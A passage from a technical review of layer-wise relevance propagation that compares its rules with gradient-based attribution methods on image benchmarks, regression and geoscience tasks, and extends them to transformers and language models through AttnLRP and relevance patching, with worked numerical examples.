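The other solution is to restructure the last layers without changing the function. It replaces ỹ with reference activations ã_j for the last hidden layer, chosen so that their weighted sum is ỹ. To find them, it subtracts the same amount t from every activation, with a minimum of zero, until the sum is right:

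```
activations:             (1, 3)     output 2·1 − 3 = −1
subtract t = 1:          (0, 2)     output 2·0 − 2 = −2  (the reference)
remaining activations:   (1, 1)     output 2·1 − 1 =  1  (the difference)
```

A large activation mostly goes into the reference, so the explanation concentrates on smaller effects. The method then rewrites each shifted neuron as three ordinary ReLU neurons:

ReLU(z) − ã = ReLU(z − ã) + ReLU(−z) − ReLU(ã − z)

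For h2, with z = 3 and ã = 2, only the first of the three is active, and its value is 1. Using LRP-0 at the output and the z⁺-rule below it now gives (2, −1), which sums to the difference of 1.

Using LRP-0 in every layer would still give (5, −6), because restructuring doesn't change the gradient. The method therefore needs a different rule in the lower layers.

Letzgus and colleagues compared their solutions with Shapley values on five small datasets, using the γ-rule with γ = 2.5 in the first layer and LRP-0 in the second. The simplest alternative was to multiply an ordinary LRP map by a constant so that it added up to the new difference. Restructuring reduced the squared error relative to this alternative by more than 22% on average, and retraining reduced it by 17%. They included only cases where the reference lay between zero and the prediction, so the test doesn't cover predictions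 below the reference.

For those predictions, their experiment on estimating age from photographs uses a modified search that lowers activations with negative weights and raises those with positive weights by a quarter as much. In the temperature example, if the user asks why the prediction is −1 °C rather than 0 °C, the two hidden activations get relevances of −0.33 and −0.67. Both relevances are negative because both activations differ from their reference values in the direction that lowers the temperature.

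The age maps change with the reference age. The whole face of a 96-year-old had positive relevance relative to age 10, but relative to 80 it was mainly the area around the eyes. A baby's face had strongly negative relevance relative to 80. A 50-year-old's face had no strong relevance of either sign relative to 40, which Letzgus and colleagues interpret as a lack of features unusual for that age group. An almost empty map can therefore be a real result in regression, provided clamping didn't cause it.

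### Matching the method to the question

| The user's question | Starting relevance | Rule | Example map |
|---|---|---|---|
| What supported B, whatever its score? | 1 | z⁺-rule | (1, 0) |
| What counted for and against B? | The unclamped logit, −1 | LRP-0 at the output, z⁺-rule below | (2, −3) |
| Why did a yes/no classifier say "no"? | The negated logit, 1 | z⁺-rule | (0, 1) |
| What favoured A over B? | A − B = 6, with the weights subtracted first | z⁺-rule | (0, 6) |
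| What counted for and against B compared with A? | B − A = −6, unclamped | LRP-0 at the output, z⁺-rule below | (3, −9) |
| What sets B apart from its likeliest rivals? | The softmax gradient | z⁺-rule, then remove negative values | (0.0025, 0) |
| Why was the prediction −1 °C and not −2 °C? | f(x) − ỹ = 1, after restructuring | LRP-0 at the output, z⁺-rule below | (2, −1) |

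## Comparisons with gradient methods on image networks

In the example network, anyone can check a map by removing an input and recalculating the score. Image networks have thousands of inputs that act together, and nobody knows the correct map in advance. Researchers therefore compare methods with indirect tests, and the ranking depends heavily on the test. The z⁺-rule ranked first in one benchmark and last in another.

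### The competing methods

Most comparisons include the plain gradient and gradient×input, along with four methods that process the gradient further:

- Integrated Gradients multiplies each input's distance from a baseline value by the average gradient on the straight line between the baseline and the input. The baseline is often a black image.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients.
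- Guided backpropagation replaces negative values with zero at every ReLU as the gradient travels back.
- Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late layer, so its maps are coarse.

The example network shows how much the first and third can differ:

| Method | Class A, logit 5 | Class B, logit −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | (−4, 9) | (5, −6) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (−4, 9) | (5, −6) |
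| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 0) | (0, 7) | (0, −5) |
| Guided backpropagation | (−2, 4) | (4, −1) |

With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients equals gradient×input, because a ReLU network without biases has the same gradient everywhere on the line from zero to the input. With a baseline of (1, 0), x1 has an attribution of 0 because it already has its baseline value. The attribution of 7 for x2 is the rise in class A's score from −2 at the baseline to 5 at the input.

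None of these methods multiplies its result by the logit, so they all give class B a nonzero map. A test that included classes with negative logits would therefore put deep Taylor decomposition at a clear disadvantage wherever the software clamps those logits to zero.

### Removing pixels in order of relevance

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced the general form of the pixel-replacement test described earlier. They replace the most relevant regions of an image first and record the score f after each step. The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

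```
AOPC = 1/(L+1) · Σ_k ( f(original) − f(after k steps) ),     k = 0, 1, …, L
```

L is the number of steps, and the test averages the result over many images. A larger value means a faster fall. In the example network, with zero as the replacement value, the test works out like this:

| Map | Order of removal | Score at each stage | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, LRP-0: (−4, 9) | x2, x1 | 5, −2, 0 | 4 |
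| A, z⁺-rule: (0, 5) | x2, x1 | 5, −2, 0 | 4 |
| B, LRP-0: (5, −6) | x1, x2 | −1, −4, 0 | 0.67 |
| B, z⁺-rule, unclamped: (−1, 0) | x2, x1 | −1, 4, 0 | −2 |
| B, clamped: (0, 0) | undetermined | depends on the order | 0.67 or −2 |

The test uses only the order of the relevances, so it can't distinguish the two maps for class A. It penalises the unclamped z⁺ map for class B, whose signs are reversed. The relevances in the all-zero map are all equal, so its result depends on how the software breaks ties.

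Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. One network classified the ImageNet images and another classified the scenes. They divided each image into 9×9-pixel regions and replaced the 100 most relevant regions, which cover 15.7% of the image. They repeated the replacement ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They always explained the predicted class, so the test rarely, if ever, involved a negative logit.

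LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, and LRP-ε did slightly better than the αβ-rule with α = 2, β = 1. Deconvolution (Deconv), a relative of guided backpropagation, came second. The plain gradient did worst, and on SUN397 it did worse than removing regions in random order. The researchers attribute this to the photographs, which differed from the training images. The network had not learned how its score should vary around such images, so its gradients there had little meaning.

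The comparison is limited evidence about gradients in general, because the gradient maps combined each pixel's three colour derivatives into one non-negative number, which removed the signs, and the study did not test gradient×input. One of the LRP-ε settings was ε = 0.01, which probably gave maps close to gradient×input. Some of LRP's lead may therefore have come from keeping the signs and multiplying by the input. The researchers, all of whom had worked on the original LRP paper, chose the test independently of LRP's conservation rule and did not tune LRP's parameters.

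They also point out a small disadvantage of LRP, which treats a score of zero as the most uncertain. For networks that choose one class out of many, they expect the most uncertain score to be positive.

As a secondary measure, Samek and colleagues compared the file sizes of the heatmaps, reasoning that a good map highlights only what matters and therefore compresses well. LRP maps of ImageNet photographs averaged 154 KB, compared with 164 KB for deconvolution and 177 KB for the gradient. An all-zero map would score better than all three because its file would be smaller.

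More generally, a photograph with patches of random colour looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the network reacts badly to the patches and not because it has lost evidence. Remove and Retrain tries to avoid this by replacing the most relevant pixels in every training image and training a new network on the results. The new network has seen such images during training, but it is not the network that the maps were meant to explain.

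### Sensitivity-n

The effect of removing pixels also depends on how many are removed at once. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the resulting map focused on the main subject only if the squares were large. They proposed a property called sensitivity-n. A map satisfies it if, for every set of n inputs, the relevances of those inputs add up to the change in the score when they are removed together. When n is the total number of inputs, this property is the same as conservation, provided that the score is zero with every input removed.

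For class A, setting inputs to zero gives:

| Inputs removed | Fall in A's score | LRP-0 | z⁺-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −3 | −4 | 0 |
| x2 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both rules satisfy sensitivity-2 but fail sensitivity-1. Occlusion-1, which removes each input separately and uses the change in the score as its relevance, gives (−3, 7). This satisfies sensitivity-1 by definition, but the values sum to 4, and sensitivity-2 requires 5. No map can satisfy both in this example, because sensitivity-1 fixes the two values. The inputs interact through the ReLUs, and a map with one number per input can't represent that interaction separately.

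In practice, one can instead measure how closely the two quantities correlate over many random sets of n inputs. This test is stricter than ranking because it takes signs into account. For class B, removing x1 lowers the score by 3 and removing x2 raises it by 5. LRP-0 gives (5, −6), which has the right signs and roughly the right sizes. The unclamped z⁺ map, (−1, 0), gets the sign of x1 wrong and gives x2 no relevance. An all-zero map implies that removing inputs never changes the score, and its correlation is undefined because its values don't vary.

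Ancona and colleagues left deep Taylor decomposition out of their comparison, so it doesn't show how well that method would do. They also left out guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, which suit only certain networks. They say the output to explain is usually the one for the correct class, which again tends to have a high score.

### Finding the right object

Another kind of test leaves the image intact and checks whether the relevance falls on the right object. In the "pointing game", a map succeeds if its most relevant pixel lies on an object of the explained class. Many photographs have the object in the middle, so a method that always points to the centre does well. The test can also be unfair, since networks often use the background. If a classifier recognises sheep by the green hillside around them, a correct map will highlight the hillside and fail.

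*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* avoids these problems by using computer-generated scenes. Each of its 10,000 images shows three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface, and the network must answer a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The background contains no useful information, and the question determines which object matters. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones that involve comparisons, counting or spatial relations.

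It measures two things. Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that lies on the target object. Rank accuracy takes as many of the most relevant pixels as the object has and calculates what share of them lie on it. The network was right about 98.2% of the simple questions, and the test explained its answer in those cases only:

| Method | Mass on target | Rank accuracy | Mass on target, large objects only | Mass on any object |
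|---|---|---|---|---|
| z⁺-rule, with the z^B-rule at the pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| α = 1, β = 0 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient×input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

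The best-performing combination of rules is the one recommended under deep Taylor decomposition. Using LRP-ε in every layer performed very poorly, and mixing it with α = 1, β = 0 brought no improvement on the simple questions. Integrated Gradients placed nearly all its relevance on objects, but more of it was on the wrong objects.

The researchers tried several versions of each method, and these figures are for the most accurate one. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with an average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with a black image, the usual default. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy was at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend. A user with an ordinary network has no known answers to tune against and might get much worse results.

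The z⁺-rule's lead over the plain gradient also depended on the size of the object. It was 0.36 over all the simple questions but only 0.09 when the object was large, so the benchmark mostly shows that the z⁺-rule is better at concentrating relevance on small objects.

The scores also depend on how the test combines the three colour values of each pixel. For mass accuracy, the best results came from squaring the values and adding them up, in some cases after setting negative ones to zero. Squaring favours maps with a few strong pixels. If a map gives 3 to a pixel on the object and 1 to a pixel outside it, the share on the object is 75% before squaring and 90% after. More importantly, squaring without first setting negative values to zero removes the signs, so a map that is negative everywhere scores the same as one with every sign flipped.

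On complex questions, the z⁺-rule again did best, with a mass accuracy of 0.82 on the objects that a question singles out, compared with 0.67 for Integrated Gradients. This part of the test omitted counting questions, at which the network was less accurate. It also omitted questions about whether an object exists when the right answer was "no", because no object in the picture matches that answer. This second omission is sensible for a test of location, but it means the test doesn't cover explanations of why the network answered that an object was absent.

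The results conflict with those of the randomisation tests, which the gradient and Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* argues that randomising weights creates a situation too far removed from the actual prediction. Both sets of results can also be valid, since a map may mark the correct object without depending on the last layers of the network.

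### Changing the answer instead of the question

The CLEVR-XAI results seem to be evidence against the theory that z⁺ maps lose their connection to the explained class. The maps highlighted the right objects in a 12-layer network, and the researchers suggested that the problem might become serious only in much deeper networks.

Sixt and Landgraf noticed that the benchmark had changed the question but never the answer being explained. They trained the same type of network, which reached an accuracy of 93.47%, close to the 93.3% of the original. For 1,000 examples, they then computed three maps with α = 1, β = 0:

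1. a map for the correct answer;
2. a map for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere";
3. a map for the correct answer to a different question about the same image.

They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, then compared the first map with one for a different question and one for a different answer. Changing the question moved the relevance to other objects, while changing the answer made no visible difference in the example maps. About ten times as many pixels differed by close to 1 when the question changed as when the answer did.

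The network's design explains the contrast. Its convolutional layers divide the image into an 8×8 grid, and the network forms all 4,096 pairs of grid locations. It attaches a numerical summary of the question to every pair before the later layers. Changing the question therefore changes the activations that LRP uses to distribute relevance, while changing the answer changes only where the backward pass starts, and the z⁺-rule soon removes the effect of that starting point.

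Rescaling would turn an entirely negative map into the inverse of a positive one, so the close match suggests that most of the wrong answers also started with positive relevance.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* suggests that producing different maps for different classes may be an overstated goal for ordinary image classifiers, in which all classes share the same features up to the last layer. But the last layer determines whether a feature counts for or against a class, so a map that ignores it leaves out part of the decision. Sixt and Landgraf give the example of altering a network to predict spheres where it used to predict cubes, which would leave such maps unchanged.

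CLEVR-XAI is still useful for testing whether a method can show which object in a scene the network attended to, and the z⁺-rule does this well. The benchmark provides no evidence that the rule can explain why the network output "sphere" rather than "cube".

### Comparing maps with a known attribution

The most direct test compares a map with the true contribution of each input. Geoscience researchers have built two tasks in which these contributions are known.

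*Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* uses artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 458 grid points. Each value is a deviation from the average. A separate function C_i turns the temperature at each point into a contribution, and the contributions add up to the target:

F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + … + C_458(x_458)

Each C_i is made of straight pieces with randomly chosen slopes and equals zero when the temperature is average. The true relevance of a grid point is then C_i(x_i), which can have either sign. The researchers generated a million examples, trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of them, and tested it on the rest. The network explained more than 99% of the variation in the target, while a linear model explained 65%.

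The average correlation between each method's map and the true contributions over the 100,000 test examples was about 0.8 for gradient×input, LRP-0, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion-1. It was close to zero for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure sensitivity rather than contributions.

This benchmark favours some methods by design. If the network had learned F perfectly, Occlusion-1 and Integrated Gradients would match the truth at every point. Suppose one grid point's function has a slope of 1 up to x = 1 and 3 beyond it. At x = 2, the true contribution is 1 + 3 = 4. Occlusion-1 gives 4, and Integrated Gradients uses the average slope to give 2·2 = 4. Gradient×input uses the slope at x = 2 and gives 3·2 = 6.

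Their average of 0.8 therefore reflects a difference between the network and F, even though the network's predictions are almost perfect. Neighbouring parts of the sea tend to have similar temperatures, so the network can probably give too much weight to one point and too little to the next without predicting less accurately. A faithful map of such a network will disagree with the "truth".

Predictions in this task can be negative, and one example has a prediction of −0.1383. As with the rejected class in the frames experiment, deep Taylor decomposition assigned no relevance, and LRP with α = 1, β = 0 gave no positive relevance. Gradient×input, LRP-0, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion-1 correlated with the truth at 0.8 to 0.85, about as well as for a positive prediction. The paper concludes that deep Taylor decomposition suits only classification and regression with positive targets.

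When averaging the correlations for α = 1, β = 0, the researchers reversed the sign whenever the prediction was negative, so this failure did not lower the average. The rule still did worse than LRP-0. Its maps matched the absolute size of the contributions better than they matched the positive contributions alone, so the rule marked important places whether they raised or lowered the prediction.

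The z⁺-rule keeps only positive contributions, but it can still give positive relevance to an input that lowers the score, as a small change to an earlier example shows. Again take h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1), but let the score be h1 − 2·h2, which equals x2 − x1 when both neurons are active. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the true contributions are −1 and 2, but the z⁺-rule gives 0.33 and 0.67. The relevance of x1 is positive because x1 also increases h1, which raises the score. A linear model has no hidden neurons through which this could happen, and the researchers found that the rule highlighted only positive contributions there.

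### Circles, squares and a rejected class

The other geoscience benchmark is the classifier of circular and square frames, for which deep Taylor decomposition returned the blank map described earlier. Its images have 65×65 pixels, and Mamalakis and colleagues trained the network on 450,000 of them. In the examples that explain the winning class, the correlations with the true map were:

| Method | Correlation with the truth |
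|---|---|
| LRP-0 in the dense layers, α = 1, β = 0 in the convolutional layers | 0.8–0.9 |
| The same with a flat rule in the lowest layers | about 0.7 |
| Gradient×input, LRP-0 and Integrated Gradients | 0.5–0.6 |
| α = 1, β = 0 throughout, and deep Taylor decomposition | 0.1–0.2 |

The last two methods did so badly because they gave positive relevance to every frame, including those that counted against the class. Mamalakis and colleagues also report that, for a larger set of samples, the mixture correlated best and α = 1, β = 0 worst.

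The mixture also gave the best map for the rejected class, whose logit was negative. Its signed rule in the dense layers assigned positive relevance to frames that supported the class and negative relevance to frames that opposed it, and the convolutional layers then produced a smooth map. This is direct evidence that a signed rule near the output works as a remedy, though it comes from one kind of artificial image.

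The ground truth used here is also a simplification. It marks which frames raised or lowered the score, but a network need not use every pixel of a frame equally, since it can recognise a square from its corners. The comparison therefore favours smooth maps that fill the frames over noisy ones, even if some of the noise correctly reflects what the network does.

Mamalakis and colleagues then tried the methods on climate simulations, using a network that counted atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of water vapour. This network was almost twice as deep. In the example they show, the maps from the gradient, gradient×input, Integrated Gradients and LRP-0 were too noisy to interpret. The maps could not be checked against a known answer, and the network was right only 62% of the time, so some of the noise may have come from the network rather than the methods. But the result suggests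 that gradient×input's good performance in the temperature benchmark may not carry over to deeper convolutional networks.

The different treatment of signs explains most of the conflict between CLEVR-XAI and the frames benchmark. CLEVR-XAI measures where the relevance falls, ignoring its sign, and its simple questions concern one object. The frames benchmark includes evidence for and against a class and tests whether a method can distinguish them. The z⁺-rule locates relevance well but can't make that distinction.

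These comparisons date from 2015 to 2022 and mostly concern convolutional networks, so their rankings may not hold for newer architectures. The 2026 comparison on graph networks, discussed earlier, also had known answers, and LRP-ε and the γ-rule again did better than the z⁺-rule.

### How often the tests meet a negative score

| Study | Output explained | Does the test use signs? | All-zero maps |
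|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | Predicted class | Only through the ranking | No count |
| Ancona and colleagues | Usually the correct class | Yes | Deep Taylor decomposition left out |
| *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* | Predicted answer, when correct | Mostly not | Blank Grad-CAM maps discarded, number not given |
| Sixt and Landgraf | Correct answer and a wrong one | Only after rescaling | No count |
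| *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* | The single output, positive or negative | Yes, with a correction for α = 1, β = 0 | One example, no count |
| Mamalakis and colleagues | Predicted class, and a rejected class in one example | Yes | One example, no count |

None of these studies reports how often a method returned an all-zero map. Averages can hide such maps, because mass accuracy and correlation are both 0/0 for them. If a study drops these cases, as CLEVR-XAI did with Grad-CAM, the average covers only the method's nonzero maps, so a method that left half of its maps blank could still rank first.

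Blank deep Taylor maps would be easy to count in the temperature benchmark. The software returns a blank map whenever the prediction is negative, so counting the negative predictions among the 100,000 test examples would be enough, without computing any maps.

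## Relevance propagation in transformers and language models

The networks discussed so far consist mainly of weighted sums and ReLUs, but language models are usually transformers, which use several other operations. A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small ordinary network, processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's running vector, called the residual stream. Normalisation layers keep the vectors at a steady scale.

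### Which deep Taylor assumptions fail

| Part of the transformer | What it computes | What deep Taylor decomposition assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | Numbers of either sign | Activations of zero or above |
| GELU and SiLU activations | z multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with z; slightly negative for negative z | ReLUs |
| Attention | Products of two quantities that both depend on the tokens | Sums with fixed weights |
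| LayerNorm and RMSNorm | Each feature divided by a number that depends on all the features | A separate sum for each neuron |

When activations can be negative, the z⁺-rule no longer guarantees non-negative relevance. For inputs of −1 and 1 with weights of 1 and 3, the products x_i·w_ij⁺ are −1 and 3, so the inputs' shares of the relevance are −0.5 and 1.5. If both weights are 1, the products sum to zero and the rule divides by zero.

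Sharing relevance by positive contributions instead of positive weights keeps the shares non-negative, but it can assign relevance to the wrong input. Suppose a GELU neuron receives contributions of 1 and −3, so its total is −2 and its output is about −0.05. If the next layer gives this neuron a negative weight, the neuron supports the class and gets positive relevance. The contribution of −3 made the neuron negative, yet the rule gives all the relevance to the other input. In a ReLU network, the same reversal happens only at the output, when the logit is negative, but in a transformer it can happen at any neuron.

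Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, use a version of the γ-rule that avoids this by checking the sign of each total:

```
if z_j > 0:   R(i←j) = (z_ij + γ·z_ij⁺) / (z_j + γ·Σ_i z_ij⁺) · R_j
otherwise:    R(i←j) = (z_ij + γ·z_ij⁻) / (z_j + γ·Σ_i z_ij⁻) · R_j
```

The added term has the same sign as the total, so it always moves the denominator away from zero. For class B of the example network, with γ = 1, the hidden neurons get (0.5, −1.5) and the inputs get (0.88, −1.88). The usual γ-rule gave (−5.76, 4.76), with both signs reversed. The signed version therefore also solves the γ-rule's problem with negative logits in ordinary classifiers.

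### Why gradient×input stops adding up

An attention head computes three things for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it compares that token's query with every key, turns the resulting scores into weights with a softmax, and averages the values:

```
q_i = query · key_i                    (score, up to a constant factor)
p_i = exp(q_i) / Σ_k exp(q_k)          (attention weight)
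y   = Σ_i p_i · v_i                    (output)
```

If two tokens have values 1 and 3 and scores 0 and 1.10, their attention weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and the output is 2.5. Gradient×input assigns 2.5 to the values, 0.41 to the keys and 0.41 to the query, for a total of 3.32. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traces this excess to the covariance between the scores and the values. Heads that attend more strongly to larger values therefore get too much relevance.

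Normalisation has a more drastic effect. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the features and divides by their standard deviation:

y_i = (x_i − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input doubles the score, and gradient×input adds up to the score. Doubling every input to layer normalization leaves its output almost unchanged, so f(kx) ≈ f(x), and by the same scaling argument gradient×input adds up to about zero. According to Ali and colleagues, the fraction of relevance that survives is ε / (ε + Var(x)), or about one millionth for a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶.

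In the example network, a LayerNorm placed after the hidden neurons turns (1, 3) into (−1, 1), so class A's logit becomes 1 + 2 = 3. With only two features, and ignoring ε, the layer returns (−1, 1) whenever h2 is larger than h1, so all its derivatives are zero and gradient×input returns an all-zero map for a class with a positive logit. With more features, the individual relevances usually aren't zero, but they still sum to zero.

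GELU also breaks conservation. At z = −2, its output is −0.05 and its slope is −0.09, so gradient×input gives z a relevance of 0.17, which has the wrong sign and nearly four times the magnitude of the output.

### Treating weights and norms as constants

Ali and colleagues replace the two problematic steps with linear ones. The AH-rule (for attention heads) treats the attention weights as constants, and the LN-rule (for LayerNorm) does the same with the standard deviation. LRP-0 then applies to what remains:

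```
AH-rule:   R(i←j) = x_i·p_ij / Σ_k x_k·p_kj · R_j
LN-rule:   R(i←j) = x_i·(δ_ij − 1/N) / Σ_k x_k·(δ_kj − 1/N) · R_j
```

Here p_ij is the weight that output j gives to token i, N is the number of values being averaged, and δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. In the attention example, the AH-rule gives the two values relevances of 0.25 and 2.25. In the LayerNorm example, the LN-rule gives the hidden neurons relevances of −1.5 and 4.5, which add up to the logit of 3.

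Both rules conserve relevance. To apply them, the user marks the attention weights and standard deviations as constants in the code and runs ordinary gradient×input, so the method needs no extra backward pass. On two trained transformers, Ali and colleagues found that the relevances summed to much closer to the output than they did with gradient×input without these constants. They attribute the small remaining gaps to biases. On a digit classifier, the sums from gradient×input without the constants were almost anticorrelated with the output.

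The AH-rule gives no relevance to queries and keys, so it can't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. It can also disagree with the effect of removing a token. Removing the first token in the example shifts all the softmax weight to the second and raises the output from 2.5 to 3. The first token was therefore lowering the output, but its relevance is +0.25. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines disagreements between LRP and removing one input at a time.

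### Rules for products and the softmax

AttnLRP sends relevance through the attention weights as well. It uses LRP-ε for linear layers, or the γ-rule for most of them in image transformers. Relevance passes unchanged through GELU, SiLU and the division in normalisation layers. The new rules cover products and the softmax (leaving out the stabiliser ε):

```
product of N factors:   each factor gets R / N
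attention weight:       R(p_i) = Σ_d p_i·v_id / (2·y_d) · R(y_d)
attention score:        R(q_i) = q_i · (R(p_i) − p_i·Σ_k R(p_k))
```

The sum in the second formula runs over the features d of the value vectors. A product depends fully on both of its factors, so applying LRP-ε or the z⁺-rule to each in turn would assign the full relevance to both and double the total. The factor of 2 halves each share to restore conservation. Shapley values with a baseline of zero give the same split.

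With an output relevance of 2.5, the attention example works out like this:

```
values:             0.125 and 1.125     total 1.25
attention weights:  0.125 and 1.125     total 1.25
attention scores:   0     and 0.21      total 0.21
```

The remaining 1.04 stays in the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues count it as the relevance of a hidden bias, because a softmax over N scores returns 1/N even when every score is zero. The product rule therefore conserves relevance among the inputs, but the softmax rule conserves it only if the total includes the bias's share.

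Earlier versions of LRP for transformers forced the softmax to pass on all the relevance it received. In the example, passing the relevance straight through would give the first score a relevance of 0.125 even though the score itself is zero, and the next LRP step would divide by zero. On a question about Mount Everest, this made relevances in LLaMa 2 reach magnitudes of about 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

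AttnLRP's rules also have weaknesses. Adding 1 to both attention scores changes neither the attention weights nor the output, but it changes the scores' relevances from (0, 0.21) to (−0.19, 0.39). The product rule's result depends on how the software groups the factors. If it computes a·b·c as (a·b)·c, then c gets half the relevance and a gets a quarter, but these shares are swapped if it computes a·(b·c).

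Achtibat and colleagues derive their rules from Taylor expansions and place them within deep Taylor decomposition. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which applies the rules to models that handle both text and images, presents them the same way. But the connection is loose, because AttnLRP expands the softmax at the actual input, which isn't a root point, and expands normalisation at zero, where its slope is 1/√ε. For ε = 10⁻⁶ that slope is 1,000, whereas the factor at a typical input is about 1. The difference goes into the bias term, which the derivation then reassigns to the input. The choice of reference point is at least as free as the choice of root points that Sixt and Landgraf criticised.

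Relevance maps can also miss the effect of word order. Some transformers add a position vector to each word vector. If the last step multiplies the gradient by the word vector alone, the map omits the relevance of the position. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution the "missing ingredient" in explaining transformers.

Most current software computes these rules as the input multiplied by a modified gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does this for forecasting models and estimates which variables influence which by averaging the absolute relevances, which discards their signs. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead applies LRP to the graph of operations that the software records during the forward pass, so new architectures don't each need their own implementation.

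### Comparisons with gradients and attention maps

Ali and colleagues tested their rules on nine datasets of text, molecules and digits. For text, they started with a sentence of blank tokens, restored the real ones in order of relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. Using both rules gave the best result on all nine. The results on two collections of film reviews show where the gain came from:

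| Method | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout (combines attention weights across layers) | 0.713 | 0.738 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 0.821 | 0.872 |
| Gradient×input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| AH-rule only | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| LN-rule only | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both rules | 0.908 | 0.939 |

The LN-rule accounts for nearly all the improvement, and on IMDB the AH-rule alone did slightly worse than gradient×input. This fits the algebra, since normalisation destroys almost all the relevance while attention only distorts it. These early tests used ordinary gradients in the MLPs, a limitation *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* also notes.

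Achtibat and colleagues used larger models. For LLaMa 2 and an image transformer, ViT-B-16, they replaced inputs with zeros, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up, and measured the area between the two logit curves. For Mixtral 8x7b, a language model that routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks, they counted how often the most relevant token lay in the passage that answered a question from the SQuAD v2 dataset:

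| Method | LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD v2 | ViT-B-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 1.54 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 1.31 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 2.60 |
| Rules of Ali and colleagues | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 2.53 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 6.19 |

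AttnLRP came first in every column, but its attention rules account for only part of the lead. On Mixtral, switching to them raised the accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70. New rules for the gated MLPs, which multiply two computed vectors, raised it to 0.78, and rules for the routing layers raised it to 0.96. The original method of Ali and colleagues didn't cover gates or routing, so Achtibat and colleagues had to extend it for the comparison.

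On ViT-B-16, most of AttnLRP's advantage over the rules of Ali and colleagues came from the γ-rule. Adding it to those rules raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06, close to AttnLRP's 6.19. Achtibat and colleagues chose the values of γ with the same kind of removal test, though they also tuned several competing methods.

The Mixtral ranking depends on the measure. When all the positive relevance was compared with the answer's location, AtMan, which suppresses one token at a time inside the attention layers, scored 0.83 and AttnLRP scored 0.72. The LLaMa test has a different weakness. It tracks a single logit, so it also counts changes that shift every token's logit equally without affecting the prediction.

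### Relevance patching

LRP can also score the internal components of a language model. Researchers who look for circuits, the groups of components behind a particular behaviour, often use activation patching. They run the model on one prompt, replace a component's activation with its value from another prompt, and measure how the output changes. This tests the component's effect directly but takes a separate run for each component.

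Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with LRP's propagation coefficient ρ, which is the number that turns an activation into its relevance:

```
activation patching:    L(with n replaced) − L(original)
attribution patching:   (n_patch − n_original) · gradient of L
relevance patching:     (n_patch − n_original) · ρ
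```

Here n is a component's activation and L is the output measure. In their main test, the model reads a sentence in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. The second prompt swaps the two people, and L is the difference between the two names' logits. They used 100 pairs of prompts and correlated each estimate with activation patching:

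| Model | Estimate | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Attribution patching | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| | Relevance patching | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | Attribution patching | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| | Relevance patching | 0.853 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | Attribution patching | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
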